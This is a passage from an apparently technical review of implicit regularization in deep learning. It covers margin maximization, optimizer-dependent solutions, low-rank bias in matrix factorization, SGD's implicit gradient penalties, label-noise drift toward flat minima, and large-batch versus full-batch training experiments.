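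This guarantee is weaker than the linear one. In a problem with constraints, a KKT point is the equivalent of a point where the gradient is zero. It must be the maximum-margin solution in a linear model, but it may not be in a deep network. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent does not reach the largest margin, and Vardi adds that a KKT point need not even be a local optimum.

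The margin in this theorem is also measured relative to the size of the parameters, whereas robustness depends on how far an input has to move before the predicted class changes. Dividing the normalized margin by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input, gives a lower bound on that distance. Because it is only a lower bound, a growing margin doesn't guarantee that the true distance grows. A later section discusses what this means for adversarial attacks.

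Lyu and Li tested the idea by training convolutional networks on MNIST with SGD. With a constant step size, the normalized margin kept rising but had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. They also report noticeably larger distances from both training and test images to the decision boundary. Training longer may therefore improve robustness, which is another reason for pruning experiments to include a full-size control with extra training.

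For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth networks. Neither covers ResNets, because adding a shortcut path usually breaks homogeneity. Six of the nine networks in the pruning study by Liebenwein and colleagues were ResNets. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) cites some later progress, a 2025 result by Cai and colleagues that links training with an exponential loss to margin maximization in non-homogeneous networks.

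### Other optimizers favour other solutions

The Euclidean norm appears in these results because gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient. Other update rules reach different solutions. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, while sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient. The table shows the solution each rule reaches on the example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5 when it starts from zero and takes steps small enough to converge.

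| Method | Final weights | What the solution minimizes | Largest change in prediction if the input moves a distance of 1 | Largest change in prediction if each feature moves by up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute weights | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Euclidean norm | 2.24 | 3 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute weight | 2.36 | 3.33 |

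Gradient descent gives the least sensitive model if we limit the total distance the input moves, but coordinate descent does better if we limit the change in each feature separately. So even in a model with two weights, whether the bias of gradient descent is best for robustness depends on which input changes we consider.

Adam behaves more like sign descent, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Soudry and colleagues had already found that Adam missed the Euclidean maximum-margin direction on a simple dataset. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites more exact results from 2024. For linear logistic regression on separable data, a different Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam converges to the direction that maximizes the margin relative to the largest absolute weight. Tsilivis and colleagues extended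 the analysis to homogeneous networks trained with a family of methods that includes sign descent, but again proved convergence only to KKT points.

Vasudeva and colleagues studied how this affects the decision boundary of a two-layer ReLU network. In their synthetic data, one class is one cluster on the left, and the other is two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The horizontal position alone classifies most points correctly, but the best boundary bends and uses the vertical position too. They proved that gradient flow turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis and produces a straight boundary. Sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, produces a bent boundary that is closer to the best one, and its test error is lower under certain conditions on the clusters.

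The proofs assume unlimited training data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer, so they don't directly describe which exact fit an overparameterized network reaches. They do give a concrete case of implicit bias without implicit regularization, in which gradient descent has a clear bias that hurts accuracy.

### Low rank in matrix factorization

How a model computes its predictions from its parameters also affects the bias. A standard test case is matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix, such as a table of film ratings, from the known ones. This is possible only if the matrix has some structure. The usual assumption is low rank, which means that every row is a combination of the same few patterns.

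Gradient descent on the matrix entries themselves doesn't recover the missing ones, because the loss depends only on the known entries. The missing entries keep their initial values, such as zero. Gradient descent can instead train the entries of two full-size square matrices, W₁ and W₂, whose product W = W₂W₁ is the completed matrix. This product can still represent every matrix, including those of high rank. But if training starts near zero and takes small steps, the result tends to have low rank, and the missing entries are often correct.

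Gunasekar and colleagues saw this in a closely related problem, reconstructing a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. They conjectured that gradient descent on the factorized version converges to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. A matrix's singular values measure the strength of its separate patterns. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute (those whose product is the same in either order), and noted that in this case the result also holds when each step uses only some of the measurements, as in SGD.

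In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) used products of more than two matrices to complete 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When many entries were known, every depth worked well and came close to the smallest nuclear norm. When few entries were known, products of three or four matrices were much more accurate than products of two. None of the tested depths minimized the nuclear norm in that case. Their solutions instead had lower effective rank, which measures how many singular values are large enough to matter.

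Their analysis of the training path explains why depth helps. In a product of N matrices, each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N) times a factor that depends on the data. If that factor is the same for two singular values of 1 and 0.01, the larger one grows 100 times as fast at depth two, about 460 times at depth three and 1,000 times at depth four. A few patterns therefore grow large and fit the data while the rest are still close to zero.

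The lowest-rank way to fill in a matrix doesn't always have the lowest nuclear norm. Suppose the top row is (1, 2) and the bottom row is (2, ?). Filling in 4 makes the second row twice the first, which gives a rank of 1 and a nuclear norm of 5. Filling in 1 gives a rank of 2 but a nuclear norm of 4. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture with counterexamples. They argue that with two factors and a starting point extremely close to zero, gradient flow is equivalent to a procedure that starts with a low-rank matrix and raises the rank only as needed.

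The bias may not correspond to any norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2021) recounts a class of completion problems in which every norm grows to infinity during training while the effective rank falls towards its minimum. A matrix with rows (?, 1) and (1, 0) shows how this can happen. No value for the missing entry gives a rank of 1, but as the entry grows, one singular value grows with it and the other shrinks towards zero. A bias towards low effective rank therefore pushes the entry up without limit, which a bias towards small norms would prevent.

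It is unclear how much of this carries over to practical networks. Vardi cites a result that gradient flow on the squared loss isn't biased towards low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small datasets. Even for a single ReLU unit trained from zero on that loss, gradient flow's choice of solution can't be described exactly as minimizing a penalty on the weights, unless the penalty is the same for every nonzero weight vector. It can be described approximately as minimizing the norm, because the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

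### Can a preference explain generalization?

In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) challenge the idea that SGD generalizes because it implicitly minimizes some penalty. They test this idea on convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum and theory already guarantees that SGD generalizes. After a single pass over T examples with a suitable step size, its expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by at most Bρ/√T, where B limits the size of the weights and ρ limits the size of the gradients.

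One example is a convex loss of two weights that is zero at every point (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The solution closest to the origin is (0, 1), but the loss is tilted, so gradient descent from the origin drifts to the right before moving straight up. With very small steps, it ends near (0.19, 1). On another convex loss, which is zero along the whole line through the same points, gradient descent goes straight to (0, 1).

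No single strongly convex penalty, such as the squared norm, can explain both outcomes. Both (0, 1) and (0.19, 1) would need to have the lowest penalty among the solutions, but a strongly convex penalty has only one lowest point on a line. Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to every penalty that meets a few mild conditions. For each one, there is a convex problem in which SGD reaches one solution even though another fits at least as well and has a strictly lower penalty.

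The team's further constructions cover penalties that may depend on the type of data, for problems where the number of parameters is at least a fixed fraction of the number of examples. In one of them, whatever the penalty, there is a good chance that many solutions match or beat SGD's on both training loss and penalty. These solutions vary so much that fitting the data with a low penalty isn't enough to guarantee generalization. SGD still generalizes in this construction, but the penalty isn't enough to explain why.

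These are worst-case problems built as counterexamples to a general theory, and they contain no neural networks or natural images. They don't contradict the exact results for linear regression and separable classification, where the loss has a known form and the bias has been proven. Implicit bias could also still help explain generalization on real data, when a penalty is combined with facts about the particular problem. When there are far fewer parameters than examples, keeping the weights within a fixed size is enough to guarantee generalization. The team leaves open whether a strongly convex penalty could describe SGD's choice in that case.

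A proof that training favours a small norm, a wide margin or a low rank therefore doesn't establish the pruning argument's second premise, that the favoured solutions generalize better, because generalization also depends on the images.

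## What does the randomness of SGD add?

Random batches don't change which solution training reaches in linear regression, but they can when a model multiplies its parameters together, as every network with more than one layer does. The simplest such model has two weights, u and v, and predicts their product. With a single training example whose label is 1, the loss is (uv − 1)²/2. Every point on the curve uv = 1 fits the example exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25).

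If the steps are infinitely small, training keeps u² − v² constant, so from (2, 1) it ends near (1.82, 0.55), where uv = 1 and u² − v² is still 3. Aladrah and colleagues show that each finite step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²g², where η is the step size and g is the prediction error, here uv − 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first update from (2, 1) leads to (1.9, 0.8), and u² − v² falls to 2.97. Training with finite steps therefore ends a little closer to the balanced solution (1, 1). Noise that keeps the errors from shrinking to zero brings it closer still.

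### Finite steps act like a penalty

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a general version of this effect for full-batch gradient descent. Write H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Gradient flow adjusts its direction continuously, so in a time η it goes from θ to

θ − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L, plus terms of order η³

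A single step of gradient descent keeps its initial direction and goes to θ − η∇L. The two differ by (η²/2) H∇L. To close this gap, Barrett and Dherin let gradient flow run on a modified loss instead:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The gradient of the added term is (η/2) H∇L. Over a time η, the term moves the parameters by −(η²/2) H∇L, which cancels the difference. Gradient descent on L therefore closely follows gradient flow on L̃, as if it also penalized large gradients.

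For example, with the loss θ²/2, a starting point of 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves to 0.9, while gradient flow on the original loss moves to 0.9048. Gradient flow on the modified loss moves to 0.9003, about 15 times closer to the gradient descent result.

In the product model, the modified loss is L multiplied by 1 + (η/2)(u² + v²). If two points have the same prediction error, the one with smaller weights has the lower modified loss. Barrett and Dherin simulated this model and found that larger step sizes led to exact fits with smaller norms.

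### Random batches add a second penalty

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extend the derivation to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They assume each epoch splits the data into m batches and uses every batch once. Lₖ is the average loss on batch k, and Hₖ is its Hessian. The steps on earlier batches move the parameters, which changes the gradient on each later batch. This adds a correction of η² Hⱼ∇Lₖ for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j.

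Over all possible orders, each batch comes before any other half the time. The average correction is therefore (η²/2) times the sum of Hⱼ∇Lₖ over all pairs of different batches. Gradient flow over the same length of time has the same correction, except that it also pairs each batch with itself. SGD lacks these self-pairs, and a penalty on the batch gradients accounts for the difference:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) · (1/m) · Σ ‖∇Lₖ(θ)‖², with the sum running over the m batches

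A mean of squares is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the penalty splits into two parts:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖² + (η/4) · (1/m) · Σ ‖∇Lₖ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖²

SGD's implicit penalty is the penalty that full-batch gradient descent already has plus a second part that the random batches add. Suppose a model has one parameter and two batches, with gradients 3 and −1. The full gradient is their average, 1, so full-batch gradient descent penalizes this point by η/4. The average squared batch gradient is 5, so SGD penalizes it by 5η/4. In general, SGD discourages solutions where the gradients of different examples point in different directions.

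When batches are small compared with the dataset, the noise part is proportional to η/B, where η is the step size and B is the batch size, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Smith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes reached similar test accuracies when η/B was the same, as long as the batches weren't too large.

Both parts of the penalty are zero where every batch gradient is zero. With the squared loss, this happens at every exact fit, so the penalty is the same for all of them and can only change the path training takes to reach one. With cross-entropy, the loss never quite reaches zero, so the penalty shrinks during training without disappearing.

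To test whether the penalty helps, Smith and colleagues added it to the loss while training a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a very small step size. This significantly raised test accuracy. The best weight for the penalty was about 0.016, the same as the step size that gave the best test accuracy in ordinary training, as the theory would suggest. In ordinary training, that step size was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. With the penalty in the loss, the same step size was best for both training and test accuracy, so large steps no longer had a special benefit for generalization.

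A second experiment tested whether the benefit came from random fluctuations in the parameters. The team replaced each SGD step with n smaller steps on the same batch, each with 1/n of the usual step size. To a first approximation, this divides the penalty by n but leaves the fluctuations unchanged. On a larger Wide-ResNet, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with n = 16, even though training with n = 16 used 16 times as many updates. This supports the explanation that the penalty produces the benefit, although larger values of n also made training unstable at smaller step sizes.

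The derivation requires the step size times the number of batches per epoch to be small, but with 50,000 images, a batch size of 32 and a step size of 0.016, it is about 24. The team calls the assumption extreme and acknowledges that the neglected terms may matter in practice and that the penalty may not help on every model and dataset.

### Does the penalty grow with the network?

The weight of the penalty, η/4, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Barrett and Dherin nevertheless conclude that smaller networks get less of this regularization and have higher test error, which is close to the third premise of the pruning argument. Their conclusion depends on how they write the penalty. For a network with p parameters, they define the regularizer as the average squared gradient per parameter, ‖∇L‖²/p, and its weight as ηp/4. This makes the weight proportional to network size, but p cancels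 when the weight and regularizer are multiplied.

They support this choice with experiments on five-layer perceptrons trained on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer. Larger networks had a smaller average squared gradient and higher test accuracy. However, dividing by p lowers the average in a larger network even if the total stays the same, and the extra width could improve accuracy for other reasons. The experiments give better evidence for the effect of step size. Larger steps led to flatter solutions and higher accuracy, and the resulting networks coped better with random noise in their parameters. This does not show that they would also cope better with noise in the input images.

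A better reason to expect a link with size is that ‖∇L‖² has one term for each trainable parameter. Fixing 85% of the weights at zero removes 85% of the terms, so the penalty at any given point cannot increase. But the penalty affects training through how much it differs between solutions, and a smaller total doesn't imply smaller differences. Liebenwein and colleagues also retrained their pruned networks with the original step sizes, so pruning didn't change the penalty's coefficient, η/4.

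One could try to measure the effect directly with the method in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare each weight update with the gradient of the loss and search for a penalty whose gradient explains the difference. Their method recovers known penalties on the weights and the penalty that theory predicts for stopping training early. They also used it to estimate the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. However, the researcher has to choose which kinds of penalty to consider, and a good match doesn't guarantee that the estimated penalty would reproduce the original network. Applying the method to SGD in networks of several widths would test the third premise more directly than comparing their test accuracies.

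### Label noise moves SGD along the minima

With the squared loss, ordinary SGD stops at any exact fit, even one that generalizes badly. Adding fresh noise to the labels at every step keeps it moving. If each label in the product model randomly goes up or down by 1, the prediction error g at an exact fit is 1 or −1 instead of 0, so u² − v² keeps shrinking. With a step size of 0.01, it shrinks by 0.01% per step and halves in about 6,900 steps. Near the curve uv = 1, the average prediction error shrinks much faster, by at least 2% per step, so training first fits the data and then the parameters drift slowly along the set of exact fits.

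Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, simulated a closely related model. SGD quickly reached the curve and then drifted along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started. These are the two points on the curve where u² + v² is smallest.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general result for the squared loss. Write f(θ; xᵢ) for the network's output on training example i. An exact fit attracts SGD with label noise if and only if it is a local minimum, among exact fits, of

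R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ‖∇f(θ; xᵢ)‖², with the sum running over the n training examples

The gradient is with respect to the parameters. In the product model it is (v, u), so R is u² + v². At an exact fit, R is also proportional to the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, a common measure of sharpness. SGD with label noise therefore drifts toward flatter minima. The theorem covers networks of any width and depth, provided the output is smooth enough.

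Blanc and colleagues worked out what this means in three simple cases. In the first, they tried to reconstruct a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Here R is proportional to the nuclear norm. Without label noise, SGD fitted the measurements but ended with a large test error, because they had not started it near zero. With label noise, the test error fell to zero. In the second, they trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in a plane. Without label noise, different random starts produced different, irregular curves, whereas with noise the networks learned simple curves that bend no more often than the points require. The third case was a two-layer network with smooth activation functions, trained on a single example. However many hidden units it has, the active ones must fall into at most two groups of identical units, so a wider network ends up no more complex, at least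 in this case.

This theorem describes training near one exact fit. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves that SGD with label noise can travel further, to an approximate stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty. The penalty's weight is ησ²/B, where σ is the size of the label noise, so larger steps, smaller batches and noisier labels strengthen the effect. Momentum at the usual setting of 0.9 multiplies the weight by ten.

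The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, without weight decay or data augmentation. They began with two networks that classified every training image correctly but generalized poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had first memorized random labels and had a test accuracy of 48%. After further training with 20% of the labels randomly changed at each step, the first matched the test accuracy of a network trained with ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as sharpness fell. The team also connects low sharpness to an upper bound on generalization error, but describes the argument as informal.

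It is less clear how this applies to ordinary SGD, whose noise fades as the network fits the data. Blanc and colleagues suggest that a large, difficult dataset might have an effect similar to that of label noise, because SGD can't fit all of it quickly, but they leave this to future work. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which ordinary SGD cycles forever, so a fixed penalty can't describe its behaviour in general.

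The weight ησ²/B doesn't contain the number of parameters either, though the sharpness it multiplies may change with network size, as in an example from Arditi and colleagues. They trained a linear network with two d by d weight matrices to reproduce its input, with noise of equal strength added to every output. At the solutions SGD favours, their formula gives a penalty of 2ηd²/B, which is proportional to the number of parameters, 2d². But increasing d also increases the number of inputs and outputs, so this doesn't show what happens when a network grows while its task stays the same.

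### Sampling noise and sparse solutions

Random sampling can affect the final solution even without label noise. In *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) proved this for the linear predictor described earlier, which has weights u² − v² and starts with every entry of u and v equal to α. They showed that the noise in SGD has the same effect as a smaller α, which favours sparse solutions (those with few nonzero weights).

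To see why, suppose SGD samples an example on which the prediction is too high by r, and the feature for this weight has the value x. The update multiplies u by 1 − ηrx and v by 1 + ηrx, so it multiplies their product by 1 − η²r²x², which is less than 1 for small steps. Gradient flow would keep the product at its initial value, α², but SGD shrinks it until the model fits every example, as if training had started from smaller weights. Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks the product, but by less, because it first averages rx over the examples, and positive and negative values partly cancel.

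For a feature whose mean square is s, Pesme and colleagues found that the effective starting value is

α · exp(−2ηs · ∫L dt)

where the integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. If s is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the integral is 10, the result is about 0.14α. The longer the loss stays high, the more strongly training favours sparse solutions. The proof covers a continuous-time model of SGD with small steps.

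The team tested this with 40 training examples and 100 features, only five of which affected the label. SGD found a more accurate solution than full-batch gradient descent from every starting value they tried. When they restarted full-batch gradient descent from the effective starting values calculated from an SGD run, it reached nearly the same solution as SGD. The task favors sparse solutions, though, because most of the true weights are zero.

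The theory doesn't show that this effect grows with the number of parameters. The lower bound on the integral depends on the starting value and on the smallest sum of absolute weights among solutions that fit the data, but not on the number of features. Pesme and colleagues expect the effect to disappear when the starting weights are large and barely move during training, and their experiments support this. Widening a network can bring it closer to this regime, depending on how the starting weights are scaled. In that case, the extra parameters would weaken the effect of the noise.

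Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that noise matters less in linear networks with full weight matrices. Noise slowed the learning of each pattern, but the networks still learned the patterns in the same order, strongest first. Without label noise, SGD ended at the same solution as gradient flow.

The two results are compatible because Pesme and colleagues used fewer examples than features, so many predictors fitted the data, whereas Corlouer and colleagues mainly studied training on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, which only one linear function can fit. Corlouer and colleagues also assume balanced layers in their proofs, the equivalent of u² = v² in the product model, which excludes the imbalance that noise would reduce. Their experiments gave similar results without this assumption,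 but there was still only one function that fitted, so noise could not affect which function was learned.

### Which minima are stable

A large step size can also rule out some minima. For the loss (uv − 1)²/2, the curvature at an exact fit is u² + v² in the steepest direction and zero along the curve of solutions. The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25).

Close to a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the prediction error by about 1 − ηS, where η is the step size and S is the sharpness. The error shrinks only if S is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.5, this limit is 4, so (1, 1) is stable, but gradient descent can't settle at (4, 0.25), even though that point fits the data perfectly. One step from (1, 1.04) changes the error from 0.04 to about −0.001, while one step from (4, 0.26) changes it from 0.04 to about −0.28.

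This limit applies without any randomness, but random batches can make it stricter. Suppose a model fits two examples exactly, and in one direction the loss has a curvature of 6 on the first example and 0 on the second. The average is 3, so full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 halves the error at each step. SGD with a batch size of 1 doubles the error whenever it draws the first example and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The minimum is stable for full-batch gradient descent but not for SGD.

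Wu and Su (2023) treat this kind of selection as implicit regularization in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Aladrah and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Wu and colleagues for the squared loss, which relates the structure of the noise to a limit on how sharp a minimum SGD can reach.

The penalty that Damian and colleagues derived for label noise also depends on this limit. When steps are small, it weights all curvatures equally. With a step size of 0.5, a direction with curvature 2 counts about 1.4 times as much as under the small-step formula, and one with curvature 3.9 nearly four times as much. As the largest curvature approaches the limit of 4, the penalty grows without bound. The modified loss of Smith and colleagues doesn't cover this regime, because the approximation behind it fails near instability.

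The limit 2/η depends on the step size, not the number of parameters. Adding parameters could still change which minima are available, but it need not make them flatter. For example, the model u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ has 2k weights, but its flattest exact fit to a label of 1 has a sharpness of 2 for every k.

### Different sharpness, same function

(1, 1) and (4, 0.25) differ in sharpness by a factor of eight, but both give a product of 1. If the model multiplies its input by uv, they make identical predictions on every input, so they generalize equally well. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection for deep ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the output. They concluded that most definitions of flatness can't directly explain generalization.

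One response is to define flatness differently. The review *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) reports that experiments have linked flat minima to good generalization, but emphasizes that the result depends on how flatness is defined. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure designed to stay the same under reparameterization. In the product model, one could use the lowest sharpness of any pair (u, v) with the same product, which is 2|uv|. This gives (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) the same value, but it no longer shows which of them SGD can reach.

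*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) points out that Dinh and colleagues considered only the largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures. In trained networks, a few curvatures stand out from the rest, and the paper argues that the size of the gap between the two groups should be related to generalization. A full answer to Dinh and colleagues' objection would also have to show that rescaling the weights doesn't change this gap.

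Another reply to Dinh and colleagues is that, although they can choose any rescaled copy of a network, SGD with label noise drifts toward the flattest one. Consider a linear predictor in which each weight wⱼ is a product uⱼvⱼ, with independent features whose mean square is 1. Once SGD has made |uⱼ| and |vⱼ| equal in every pair, the sum of the curvatures is 2 Σ|wⱼ|, which depends only on the function. Moving toward flatter minima then reduces the sum of absolute weights, which lowers test error if the right answer is sparse. The objection therefore shows that sharpness alone can't predict generalization, but SGD may still find better functions by moving toward flatter minima.

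In other models, this preference does not affect the function the network computes. In the two-layer linear network that Arditi and colleagues studied, every exact solution reproduces the input, whatever its sharpness. When the label noise was stronger in some directions than in others, SGD favoured first-layer matrices whose singular values were the fourth roots of the noise variances. This implicit bias is clear, but it affects neither the network's accuracy nor its sensitivity to changes in the input.

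## Do networks generalize worse when the randomness is removed?

One way to test whether sampling noise matters in practice is to train the same network with less of it and compare test accuracy. The easiest method is to increase the batch size, but this also reduces the number of updates. One pass through 50,000 images gives about 390 updates with batches of 128, and only about 12 with batches of 4,096. A network trained on large batches may therefore do worse simply because it has had too little training.

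### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches containing 10% of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They used Adam and continued each run until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but test accuracy was lower with the large batches. The table gives averages over five runs. TIMIT is a collection of speech recordings.

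| Network | Dataset | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| VGG type | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| AlexNet type | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
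| VGG type | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

To measure sharpness, the team searched for the highest loss they could reach by moving each parameter θᵢ by at most 0.001 · (|θᵢ| + 1):

sharpness = 100 · (highest loss nearby − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ))

By this measure, the large-batch solutions were roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. The loss rose steeply in only around 5% of directions and was fairly flat in the others.

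Keskar and colleagues propose that noisy updates knock the parameters out of sharp minima, and that large batches have too little noise to do this. To test the idea, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved a copy after each one, and then continued training every copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended at sharp minima with low test accuracy, while later copies ended at flatter minima with higher test accuracy. So large-batch training can reach a flat minimum once small batches have brought the parameters into a flat region.

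Their results with data augmentation fit this explanation less well. With augmentation, the VGG-type network reached 90.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using large batches and 89.82% using small ones, even though the large-batch solution had a sharpness of 469. On CIFAR-100, the large-batch network was almost three points more accurate, with a sharpness of 271. Sharpness alone therefore can't explain why the large-batch networks were less accurate in the original runs.

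### Too few updates

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued in *Train longer, generalize better* that networks trained with large batches generalize worse because they receive too few updates. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for one network) and made three changes to large-batch training.

They first raised the step size by the square root of the increase in batch size, or about 5.7 times for a batch 32 times as large. This keeps the variance of the noise in one update the same, because that variance is proportional to η²/B. Next, they changed batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales signals using their mean and spread over the current batch, by computing these statistics over groups of 128 examples within each large batch. Finally, they trained for up to 32 times as many epochs, so that small-batch and large-batch training had the same number of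 updates. Each column of the table adds one change to those before it, and the figures are validation accuracies.

| Network | Dataset | Small batches | Large batches | Larger steps | Grouped normalization | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| AlexNet type | CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.40% | 88.20% |
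| ResNet44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.10% | 88.60% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| AlexNet type | CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.50% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

All three changes together closed the gap, except for 0.13 points for the Wide ResNet. The first two changes, which added no updates, recovered 4.4 of the 6.7 points lost for ResNet44 and 7.4 of the 8.2 lost for VGG. These figures support a weaker claim than that of Hoffer and colleagues, who attribute the gap to the number of updates rather than the batch size.

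They also found that training longer at the initial, high step size improved final accuracy, even when validation error had stopped falling. The improvement appeared only after they lowered the step size. This may be why Keskar and colleagues still saw a gap after waiting for the loss to level off.

The experiment shows that large batches need not hurt generalization, but not that networks can generalize well without noise. The team used larger steps to preserve the noise, and got similar results with smaller steps by multiplying each example's gradient by a random number.

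### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed sampling noise by training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They cite an earlier study by You and colleagues (2020), which found that full-batch gradient descent couldn't match SGD no matter how long it ran.

Their SGD baseline ran for 300 epochs with batches of 128, momentum, weight decay, and random crops and flips. Full-batch training with the same settings gave an accuracy 20 points lower. The table shows how the team closed the gap.

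| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The longer schedule raised the step size slowly over 400 updates because full-batch training was unstable, with frequent jumps in the loss. Gradient clipping limits the damage from these jumps by scaling any gradient with a norm above 0.25 down to a norm of 0.25, which shortens the step without changing its direction. At this point, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, so the remaining difference of almost two points was no longer a failure to fit the data.

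To close the gap, the team added the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD, the mean squared gradient over batches. They divided the training images into fixed blocks and penalized the squared gradient of each block's loss, so the penalty involved no sampling. Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would have taken a lot of computation, so they estimated it by taking a tiny step along each block's gradient and measuring how much that gradient changed.

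At the original step size, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70% with blocks of 128 images and to 94.97% with blocks of 32. Doubling the step size then raised these figures to 95.54% and 95.68%. Without the penalty, doubling the step size gave 93.75%, slightly below the original 93.85%, so larger steps helped only in combination with the penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD changed accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, a difference within the variation between runs. This would be expected if SGD already supplies the same kind of regularization.

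The noise in SGD can therefore be replaced, but it still affects generalization. Full-batch training matched SGD's accuracy only with an added term that imitates a known effect of mini-batches. Without that term, accuracy was about two points lower, even though the network fitted the training data equally well. Both methods also used weight decay, so neither relied on implicit regularization alone.

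The match also doesn't prove that SGD gets its accuracy from this penalty, because two procedures can reach the same accuracy with different penalties, and possibly with different networks. The penalty's weight is proportional to the step size, which peaked at 0.8 in full-batch training and at 0.1 in SGD, so at its peak the explicit penalty was eight times as strong as the formula implies for the SGD baseline.

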